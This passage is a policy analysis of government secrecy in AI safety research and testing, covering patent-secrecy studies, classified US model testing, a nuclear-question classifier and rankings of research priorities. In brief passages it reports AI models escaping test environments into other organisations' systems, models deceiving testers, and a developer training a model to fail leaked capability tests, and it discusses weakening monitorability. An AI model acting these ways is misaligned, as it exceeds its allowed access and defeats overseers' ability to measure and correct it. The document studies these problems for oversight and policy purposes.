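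Gross identified 6,353 secret applications that later became patents. They can't simply be compared with ordinary patents, because officials had picked out the more important inventions. Gross therefore used the sudden end of the programme, which meant that an application filed in 1940 could have been secret for five years, but one filed in 1945 for only a few months. He compared secret patents with others from the same filing year and technical field, then checked whether the difference changed as the period of secrecy got shorter.

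Relative to comparable patents, secret patents held by companies without wartime research contracts were about 13 percentage points more likely to be cited by a later patent if they dated from 1945 rather than 1940. Contractors' patents showed no such difference, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with trusted firms.

The orders also changed what companies worked on. For every additional 10% of a company's wartime patents in a field that the government made secret, the company was about 2.7 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50. The effect was still 2.5 points a decade later. It fell mainly on small companies and those without government contracts. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont. By 1949, the difference between these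 terms and those from non-secret patents had disappeared.

However, secrecy worked as the government intended. New technical words from the titles of secret patents did not become noticeably more common in books until 1945.

Gross's results on citations are less certain than those on companies. The patent office began printing citations only in 1947, so the data exclude any earlier follow-up work, and only the estimates for 1943 and 1945 are statistically distinguishable from the 1940 estimate. It is also unclear how much secrecy harmed American invention overall, because the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

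### The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951

Congress made the system permanent in 1951. Each order now lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. The Federation of American Scientists counts 6,471 orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024.

De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied secrecy orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. Nobody can cite a secret patent, so they looked at the older, public patents on which the secret inventions had built. They found 505 whose successors had been secret for at least three years. They matched these with 1,244 others from the same fields and years that had been cited equally often up to that point, but whose successors were not secret.

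If secrecy blocks a line of research, inventors should also build less on the older patents. During the secrecy period, older patents with secret successors received 1.35 fewer citations than the matched patents, or 41% of the sample's average of 3.31. Five years after the secrecy ended, the shortfall was 45%, so the lost work had not reappeared. A statistical model better suited to count data gives smaller reductions of 29% and 33% respectively.

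The most convincing check uses orders that lasted less than a year. The patent office published applications only once it granted them, usually after more than a year, so these orders hid nothing that would otherwise have been public. They had no significant effect on citations. The loss of citations also appeared only among inventors more than 500 kilometres away, who were less likely to have heard about the work in other ways.

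Inventors in sensitive fields might have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents, which would look the same in the data as a drop in inventing. The decline among companies without defence research contracts makes this less likely to be the full explanation, but de Rassenfosse and colleagues couldn't observe inventions that nobody tried to patent. Citations also measure how much research followed, not how valuable it was. Both studies concern inventions whose owners wanted to patent them, whereas an AI company might have kept its method secret anyway.

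*Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (2020), an earlier draft, found that US government agencies were an exception to the decline and continued to build on the lines of research that included the secret inventions.

### Classifying Project A

The opening section's invented example can include this choice. Project A, on battlefield robustness, costs 9.5 and gives its funder a private benefit of 8. It also has a global benefit of 10, of which the funder receives 20%. Other countries' use of the research in their own systems accounts for 6 of that 10.

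If the funder classifies the research, the world loses those 6 units. Other countries bear 4.8 units of the loss, and the funder bears 1.2 because some foreign accidents would harm it too. A funder that counts only its own gains will therefore classify Project A whenever secrecy gives it an advantage worth more than 1.2 units.

If the advantage from secrecy is worth 2 and comes entirely at the expense of rivals, the project is worth 10.8 to the funder, up from 10, but its value to other countries falls from 8 to 1.2. The total value to the world falls from 18 to 12. If secrecy brings no advantage but the law requires it anyway, the project is worth only 8.8 to the funder. That is less than it costs, so the funder would cancel it and the world would get nothing.

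The decision depends heavily on how exposed the funder is to other countries' accidents. In the table, the advantage of secrecy stays at 2 and only the funder's share of the 6 units changes.

| Funder's share of the benefit from foreign use | What classifying costs the funder | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | classifies |
| 20% | 1.2 | classifies |
| 33.3% | 2 | indifferent |
| 50% | 3 | shares |

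The Soviet case belongs near the bottom of the table. An unauthorised Soviet launch would probably have hit the United States, and describing a simple lock gave away little, so sharing was clearly in America's interest. By the 1990s the locks had become more complex, so sharing them would have given away much more. In the example's terms, the advantage of secrecy had risen well above 2, and a country would share only if it was much more exposed.

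For AI, how much a foreign failure harms the funder depends on the kind of failure. If a foreign army's software mistakes a tractor for a tank in a distant war, the funder may hardly be affected. The same mistake on the funder's own border, or one involving an ally's missiles, could draw the funder into a war. A foreign AI system that escapes its operators and spreads across the internet could harm the funder wherever it started. A selfish government therefore has more reason to share research on superhuman alignment than most research on battlefield robustness.

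Secrecy could be worth even that exposure if only one country knew how to control superhuman systems, because it could use them while its rivals had to wait. Its leaders might consider that lead worth almost any sacrifice. But the rivals might go ahead without the method, and the country that had kept it secret would then be exposed to their failures.

The patent studies suggest two corrections to the example. Secrecy rarely destroys all foreign use, because other people rediscover what was kept secret. If, using the citation figure, secrecy destroyed only 41% of the 6 units, the funder would lose about 0.5 and would have even less reason to share. But rediscovery would also shorten the funder's advantage, as it shortened GCHQ's.

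The other correction favours openness. De Rassenfosse and colleagues counted only citations from American patents, so the decline they measured was in American follow-up research. The example leaves out any such loss at home. If classifying Project A also meant 1 unit less further progress by the funder's own companies and universities, secrecy would have to be worth more than 2.2 to justify classifying it. With an advantage of 2, the funder would share the research.

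The people who classify research may not count that loss. If the 2020 draft is right that government agencies kept building on secret inventions, an agency that orders secrecy still has the research it needs, while companies and universities lose access to research they don't know exists.

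## Classified testing of AI models in the United States

American agencies now test AI models for dangerous abilities before companies release them, and most of what they learn stays with the government and the companies. Only part of this information is secret by law. The National Security Agency's test of hacking ability is classified, as is much of what the government knows about nuclear weapons, and an official who leaked classified test material could go to prison. Many other rules and results are unclassified but unpublished, including White House rules that the White House could publish at any time.

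Secrecy affects testing more than research. DARPA expects AI Forge teams to use open-source licences, so a new testing method may be public even if its results on an unreleased model are secret.

### What CAISI tests and what it publishes

Most publicly known testing runs through CAISI, the centre at NIST. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

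Companies often remove some or all of the safeguards from the model versions they give to CAISI. Testers need these versions to find out whether a model can break into a network, because the ordinary version may refuse to try. They would also be very useful to criminals, which is a good reason to test them privately even when the work involves no government secrets.

Staff from other agencies can take part in the tests and regularly give CAISI feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments". NIST says only that the agreements "support" such testing, meaning that they permit it but do not require it.

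The announcement doesn't list the models, the test questions or the scores. It also doesn't include the number of tests done in classified settings, so outsiders can't work out from it what share of the testing is secret.

CAISI does publish some results, including a September 2025 comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Anyone could download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI didn't need the company's permission to test them. The public may therefore learn more from CAISI about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of unreleased American ones.

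### The NSA's benchmark and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so some people outside government may see them, but the order has no rule for choosing who. The Treasury, the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA lead the work, while CAISI's parent agency, NIST, is only one of the bodies they consult.

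The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model counts as covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and help choose those partners. The order doesn't authorise any licensing requirement.

Officials had finished the framework by early August, but the White House decided not to publish it, although the order hadn't made it classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted an official as saying of unclassified documents, "That doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. Much of the industry didn't even know who was on the list of trusted partners, according to Fortune's *Washington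 is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

Sources briefed on the framework described parts of it to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies only to closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, where employees' access is limited and detailed logs are kept.

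The framework leaves out open models, even though an attacker can download one and strip out its safeguards. The government can download the same model, so it doesn't need a framework to test it.

### The intelligence chief's task force and the accord

In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. *The Super Intelligence Force* (Brooks, 2026) adds that the task force will deal with consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies. So although an intelligence official leads it, much of its work may be unclassified.

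Its first published deadlines concern the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it independently. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding.

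In early December the companies agreed to a schedule. By 31 December 2026 each is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

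The companies can apparently choose whether to publish what the auditors find, since neither the four layers nor the published December commitments require it. The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, requires companies to announce how they will introduce controls against models getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". The public should therefore learn what controls each company plans, but perhaps not whether they work.

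Companies sometimes publish bad news. Before the accord, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI reported incidents of their own. METR was also able to publish its critical review of Anthropic's risk report. Google, Meta and Nvidia must also warn their shareholders about serious risks, but such warnings are usually too general for a safety researcher to learn much from them.

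### The filter for nuclear-weapons questions

An AI company can't easily test whether its model gives away nuclear-weapons secrets, because its staff mostly aren't allowed to know them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, knows them, but it can't give the company a list of forbidden answers without revealing the secrets.

The NNSA and Anthropic worked around this problem. They became partners in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude in a secure environment. The agency then listed signs that separate conversations about developing weapons from those about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that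 labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

Anthropic also had data it couldn't share, its users' conversations, so it generated artificial ones from examples the NNSA supplied. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. The classifier labelled them, the NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic used the agency's comments to improve the classifier before the next round.

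| Information | Who received it |
|---|---|
| Classified knowledge about weapons | stayed with the government |
| List of warning signs | Anthropic |
| Real users' conversations | stayed with Anthropic |
| Artificial test conversations and their labels | the NNSA and Anthropic |
| The approach to building the filter | offered to other leading AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body |
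| Outline of the method and overall scores | everyone |

In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the conversations about weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. The other 3.8% were all weapons conversations that it missed. Since it missed 5.2% of the weapons conversations, these must have made up about 73% of the test (3.8 divided by 5.2). They are a tiny fraction of what people ask Claude, so the overall accuracy is a poor guide to how the classifier performs in use.

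The absence of false alarms in the test also does not rule out many false alarms in use. If the test had 300 conversations, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless conversations would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, and 10 out of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects were about building weapons, it would catch nine or ten of the dangerous conversations and flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

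The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a portion of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic has given no detection rate for real conversations. Calculating one would be hard because Anthropic would have to find the dangerous conversations that the classifier missed.

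The government also gained from the partnership, which Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) traces to efforts to use Claude safely in top secret environments. The benefit to other countries depends on whether they can copy the filter. A university couldn't rebuild it from Anthropic's public account, which doesn't include the list of warning signs. Britain or France probably could, because their own nuclear experts could write a similar list.

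### The December 2026 cryptography findings

The NNSA already knew its secrets when it tested Claude, but a test can also produce a dangerous discovery that the government didn't have. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and have tightened security around their most capable models.

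The companies say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The remedy is to switch to those standards, which a bank can do without knowing how the attack works. Withholding the method therefore hinders defenders less than it would with many other flaws.

The companies also didn't name the affected algorithms, so the bank can't tell which of its systems to switch first. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government had explained whether the findings break the algorithms or only weaken the mathematics behind them. Without those details, speculation grew increasingly dire, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Naming the algorithms might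 have calmed people who use other ones, but it would also have shown attackers where to look, and an attacker with a strong AI model might not need much more information.

Other countries depend on the same cryptography, and at least one ally learned more than the public did. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026), the United States briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, so it could have gained from knowing about a weakness before anyone else, as GCHQ might have in the 1970s. But on 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster switch to the new standards, which will remove that advantage.

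Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post, explains how outsiders can check such claims. Anyone can run the HAWK attack against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. The attack on AES only saves time, which is harder to confirm. Even when a computer has checked a proof, experts may have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

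This difference also determines how much outsiders could verify about a secret finding. A company that can break a cipher in practice can demonstrate it without revealing the method, by recovering a key that an outsider has chosen. If the finding is only a mathematical weakness, outsiders have to see the argument to verify it.

### What secret tests prevent and what they cost

A developer who knows the questions in a test for dangerous abilities can train a model to fail them. Suppose a test has 100 hacking tasks, the government considers a model dangerous if it completes at least 40, and a certain model can complete 50. If 40 tasks leak at random and the developer trains the model to fail them, it will fail about 20 that it could otherwise have completed. Its score will drop to about 30, although it could still complete about half of any new set of similar tasks.

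The temptation is fairly weak while the NSA's review is voluntary, because a company can decline to take part. It would be much stronger if Congress made the review compulsory.

Published tests could also help attackers. The hacking tasks a government chooses to test are a fair guide to which attacks work, and publishing detailed questions about nuclear or biological weapons could do more harm. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a related tension in the systems under review, which may strengthen defences but also make sophisticated attacks easier to carry out.

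The main drawback of secrecy is that a faulty test may go unnoticed. The TrojAI programme published its final report, so researchers know that its perfect detection scores didn't hold up on harder models. If the NSA's benchmark has a similar flaw, only the people allowed to see it can find the flaw, and some of them designed the benchmark. Academics can't help improve it, and allied governments can't compare their results with the NSA's unless Washington shares them.

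### Releasing methods without the threat details

On 9 September, ARI (2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework for reviewing AI models. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security, but wanted to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needs to see it before writing its own rules.

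The letter concerns the framework, which is unclassified, but the government could treat the classified benchmark in a similar way. TrojAI's evaluators explained how they scored detectors while keeping the test models secret. NIST seems to be doing something similar with ordinary AI performance. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the platform uses "exclusive data" to grade models. The NSA could publish the kinds of task it uses, the scoring rules and the margin of error, and keep the tasks themselves secret. It could also release old tasks once software companies had fixed the flaws involved, so that outsiders could check whether the test measured what it was supposed to.

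Releasing old questions wouldn't work for tests about nuclear weapons, because the answers stay dangerous for decades. Instead, the government could give a few independent scientists clearance to inspect the tests, and they could publish their judgement without the details, much as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. Outsiders would still have to trust the reviewers, but that is better than trusting the agency alone.

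### If the government built advanced AI itself

Under all these arrangements, companies build the models. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what should happen if the US government instead took direct control of developing artificial general intelligence. The paper takes no position on whether the government should do so.

In this proposal, technical teams would have to report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. The reports would go to the project's leaders, its internal auditors and a separate risk-monitoring team. Staff could raise objections anonymously through a representative, and whistleblowers would have legal protection. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to refuse permission to train a new model.

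Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests an emergency channel modelled on the CRITIC system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

These measures could get a warning to the president quickly, but they mostly share information within the project. A company in London or Beijing wouldn't learn from them how to fix the same fault. At present, AI companies publish some of their safety research without needing anyone's permission, which is how the rest of the industry learned about RLHF. In a classified project, researchers would probably need approval for every paper. Congress could keep more of this research public by giving the board the power to order publication as well as to stop training.

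The project would have to share the methods it developed for verifying that countries were keeping to an agreement limiting AI, because no country would trust a method it did not understand. It would also work on verification standards with foreign partners.

The harm from keeping other safety methods secret would depend on how far ahead the project was. If no other country could build comparable systems for ten years, few people abroad would need the methods yet. If China were six months behind, its developers would need them almost immediately, but that is probably when American officials would be least willing to share them.

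## State-funded research compared with what specialists rank highest

Secrecy affects only the research that a government has already chosen to fund. If national motives distort that choice, state programmes should lack some of the research that independent specialists value most. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a detailed ranking in 2025 that allows a rough check of this.

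### The 2025 survey

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical research into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew about. Fifty-three responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Of the 43 who described their jobs, about half were academics and only one worked mainly for a government.

Respondents rated research areas for importance and tractability on scales from 1 to 5. The importance rating was how strongly they agreed that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage. The tractability rating was how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a score out of 25, and left out 29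 areas that had too few ratings.

| Rank of 76 | Area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | tests for deception, scheming, persuasion and a model's awareness of its situation | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
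| 4 | monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 5 | tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| 74 | why oversized networks still learn well | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 75 | how training algorithms bias what a model learns | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 76 | the mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

The specialists clearly preferred practical testing and monitoring to theory, but the exact ranks mean little. The 105 areas received 546 assessments, or about five each, and the top area's importance score came from three people. If a fourth person had given it a 3, it would have dropped from first to joint fourth. Many of those invited had written the papers that O'Brien and colleagues used as examples of each area, so some may have favoured their own field. This can't be checked because the survey was anonymous.

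O'Brien and colleagues describe the field in much the same terms as governments do. The subtitle of *Expert Survey* refers to "AI Reliability & Security", and the survey's opening page gave its subject as "AI Assurance and Reliability". When the team presented the paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, they changed "Reliability" to "Safety" but kept the same 105 areas. So a government programme with "reliability" in its name may cover much the same research as one with "safety".

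### How state programmes compare

Governments already fund much of the research that specialists rank near the top. American agencies test models for hacking ability and nuclear knowledge, Britain's AI Security Institute tests whether models would sabotage safety research, and AI Forge asks for ways to keep agents within limits. An intelligence agency wants to know what a new model can do to its own country's networks, so it has its own reason to support the work specialists recommend.

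The older defence programmes come out lower, but so do several well-known ideas for supervising systems stronger than their supervisors.

| Research | Closest area in the survey | Rank of 76 | Importance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | explainability | 40 | 4.00 | 13.71 |
| GARD | robustness to small changes in the input | 65 | 3.25 | 9.75 |
| TrojAI | defences against poisoned data and backdoors | 36 | 3.75 | 14.06 |
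| CLARA | formal verification | 54 | 3.82 | 11.80 |
| Superhuman alignment | debate between AI systems, judged by people | 32 | 4.10 | 14.35 |
| Superhuman alignment | getting a model to reveal what it knows | 39 | 4.25 | 13.81 |
| Superhuman alignment | using weaker AI systems to train stronger ones | 47 | 4.00 | 12.89 |
| Superhuman alignment | splitting a task into parts that are easier to judge | 63 | 3.22 | 10.07 |

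The four defence topics average 12.3 and the four superhuman ones 12.8, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few respondents. GARD also matches the survey's areas only loosely, because the area on deceiving cameras and other sensors had too few ratings to rank. Taken at face value, the survey gives little support to the claim that national motives have diverted money from much better research.

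However, the survey is a poor test of the part of the claim about superhuman alignment. Its importance scale stops at 5, so a respondent who gave 5 to research that would prevent a crash killing 200 people couldn't give a higher score to research that would prevent human extinction. The case for superhuman alignment depends mostly on that difference in scale. The tractability question also gives lower scores to research that needs more than two years, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. The score doesn't measure additionality either, because respondents didn't estimate how much of each kind of research companies or armies would pay for anyway.

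Areas that scored high on importance but low on tractability may be more useful to a government with a large budget than the top five. Controlling access to models scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, and stopping a model from copying itself elsewhere scored 4.00 and 2.75. Most of these areas concern protection against theft or tampering. O'Brien and colleagues think they need more than $10 million and two to five years. A state that fears losing its best models to a rival has a strong selfish reason to fund this work.

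Respondents disagreed most about AI systems designed so that people can verify their safety, the idea behind Britain's Safeguarded AI programme. This approach had a middling rank of 45th overall, but some respondents were enthusiastic about it and others were sceptical.

### Other lists of priorities

The first *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and colleagues, 2025) came out of a meeting in April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It combines existing research agendas into a list much like that of the 2026 edition, but doesn't rank the topics. It surveys the field well, but almost any government can find its own programme on the list, so it is little help in judging whether state-funded research differs from what specialists consider most important.

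Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* ranks research and other measures, but only in security, which is the company's business. The most cost-effective priorities were shared resources, assessment methods and incident response plans. The most important ones tended to need action by governments or other large institutions. IAPS found something similar about protecting models from theft.

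A 2026 study by MIT researchers ranked risks instead. MIT Sloan lists the five that experts thought most likely to cause the most severe harm within five years: dangerous capabilities, competitive pressures, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from concentrated power above 10% even if governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions.

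A security agency has good reason to study weapons and cyberattacks, but much less reason to study concentrated power, because its own government may be the one gaining that power. If national motives leave a gap in research, it is likely to be here. The IAPS survey doesn't show how specialists would rank this work, because methods for preventing AI from concentrating power were among the 29 areas with too few ratings.

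### The National Science Foundation's civilian programme

If military buyers cause the preference for near-term reliability, a civilian funder should have different priorities. An earlier civilian programme, the National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two budget years in partnership with Open Philanthropy and a second charitable funder, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for the programme because it was concerned about risks from advanced AI. Universities could apply for up to $800,000 over three years or $1.5 million over four, which gave them much longer to produce results than AI Forge's one year. NSF now lists the programme as archived.

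NSF excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, which was GARD's whole subject. It also excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy. The second exclusion addressed the problem that *Safetywashing* measured a year later.

NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, still mostly about near-term reliability and largely on robots, vehicles, power grids and reinforcement learning. A Princeton team, for example, would build software that monitors a robot and intervenes when necessary. Only two projects were clearly about generative AI, and only one of those, a Harvard project on safety theory for the "near and long term", might count as superhuman alignment. By comparison, superhuman alignment was the topic of one of AI Forge's first 15 challenges and three of the eight British grants with detailed public descriptions.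 Project counts are only a rough guide to spending by topic, which is even harder to establish in China, where "safety" grants may pay for political filters.

A civilian agency working with a charity worried about advanced AI ended up with much the same mix of research as DARPA. Timing explains some of this, because the first proposals were due only six months after ChatGPT's release, when many university groups knew more about robots than about language models. The rules probably mattered too. Applicants had to define safety precisely and provide rigorous evidence of it, and the larger projects had to include experiments on a real system. These requirements are sensible for a self-driving car but very hard to meet for a system whose work nobody can judge.

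This suggests that much of what looks like a national skew is a preference for results that people can check. Generals want equipment that works and scientific reviewers want evidence, so both favour such results. The specialists in the IAPS survey may share this preference, since they agreed most closely about testing and monitoring. Alignment researchers wrote the agenda for Britain's Alignment Project, which had a different mix of research.

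### Does research on present systems carry over to stronger ones?

The preference for checkable results would do little harm if methods developed on today's models also worked on much stronger ones. RLHF, for example, began with simulated robots doing backflips and now helps train models that write software. Princeton's robot supervisor resembles the monitors that developers use to stop AI agents from doing damage. Today's models also sometimes deceive their testers, so researchers can study deception in systems still too weak to do the worst kinds of harm.

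Supporters of this view can add that AI improves in steps, so if a method starts to fail on one generation of models, researchers can repair it before the next. Waiting until superhuman systems exist to work on their alignment would be worse, and purely theoretical work on them risks solving the wrong problem.

The objection is that developers can only fix failures they notice. An engineer can see cracks in an overloaded bridge, but a model's failures may not show in its scores. RLHF relies on people recognising good answers, and tests rely on the model behaving the same way when it isn't being tested. If either condition fails, a model that has only learned to satisfy its evaluators may score as well as one that behaves as intended.

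Recent British findings on monitoring are relevant to this dispute. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another's actions, written reasoning, or both. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how such oversight might weaken. By December the institute had test results, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

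This counts against the more optimistic view, because a safeguard that works on one generation of models may work less well on the next. The institute did detect the decline by testing actual models, but nobody can be sure that the next failure will be visible.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as a company's employees, a change it would gain from. The argument is sound, because even a good test of the finished model can't prevent something that happened during development.

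A buyer may not care how well a method carries over. Suppose a monitoring method prevents 10 units of harm in its first year. If it keeps 90% of its value from each year to the next, it prevents 100 units in total, but if it keeps only half, it prevents 20. An army that plans to replace its systems after a year gets 10 units either way, so it would pay the same price in both cases, even though the longer-lasting method prevents five times as much harm overall.

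The evidence so far suggests that reliability research partly carries over to newer models. TrojAI's experience suggests that ways of posing a problem and measuring success last better than particular defences. A funder could find out more by setting aside a little of each grant to rerun the method on models released a year or two later. This would cost far less than the original research and would show which reliability projects deserve more long-term funding.

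### What rivals could share

The global benefit of a state's research also depends on whether other countries can use it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four dangers of working with a rival. Joint research might advance AI in general, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets about other technology, or give the rival a chance to plant a hidden flaw.

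Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification and shared protocols were easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and model testing. Verification means confirming a claim about an AI system or a data centre, which can be done without revealing much else. Confirming that a company trained a model on a particular dataset reveals less than finding out what the dataset was. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limited what countries revealed by letting foreign aircraft photograph their territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. A rival might still build a secret way to fake compliance into a jointly designed verification system, so they suggest developing such systems openly and paying people to find flaws. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what both sides already know.

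Testing is harder to share because testers look for ways to get a model's best performance, and those methods can make the model more useful to anyone. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their performance on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their systems. A test of hacking ability may also require details of a country's own networks.

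These conclusions fit poorly with the rankings in the IAPS survey. Tests for weapons dangers rank second and tests of hacking ability fifth, but they are among the hardest to share with a rival. Verification built into hardware ranks 49th and formal verification 54th. A government that followed the specialists' advice exactly would therefore fund a good deal of research it had reason to keep secret. Better methods for designing and scoring tests, which rank 14th, are a promising exception. Bucknall and colleagues think basic research on the science of testing carries less risk of leaking sensitive information.

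They examined only four areas and didn't try to measure the benefits of cooperation. The first *Singapore Consensus* reaches similar conclusions about areas of mutual interest, but it cites their work and shares several contributors, so it is not independent support.

### Possible remedies

A government could reserve part of its safety budget for research on systems whose work people can't check. Officials would be tempted to stretch the definition to meet the quota. DARPA, for example, could have met a 20% quota by using the looser count of AI Forge's first challenges, without changing the list. Outside researchers could classify the projects instead, though they might favour their own fields. A reserved budget would also need longer grants and different standards of evidence, or applicants would use it for more reliability research.

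Requiring publication makes research more useful to other countries, but doesn't by itself lead a government to fund different projects, and it can stop some from being funded. In the invented example of battlefield robustness, secrecy raised the project's worth to its funder from 10 to 10.8. If the project cost 10.5, the government would fund it in secret but not if it had to publish. The requirement would then prevent a project worth 12 to the world. AI Forge presumes open licences and requires approval for exceptions, which seems a reasonable compromise for research that doesn't reveal how to attack anything.

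Joint funds deal more directly with the problem that each country counts only its own share of the benefit, because partners can split the cost of a project that none of them would fund alone. Each country would still prefer the others to pay, and Britain's experience shows that a first round of funding may not lead to a second. In the NSF programme, a charity's money didn't change the choice of projects much, so a partner that wants different research probably has to help write the call for proposals.

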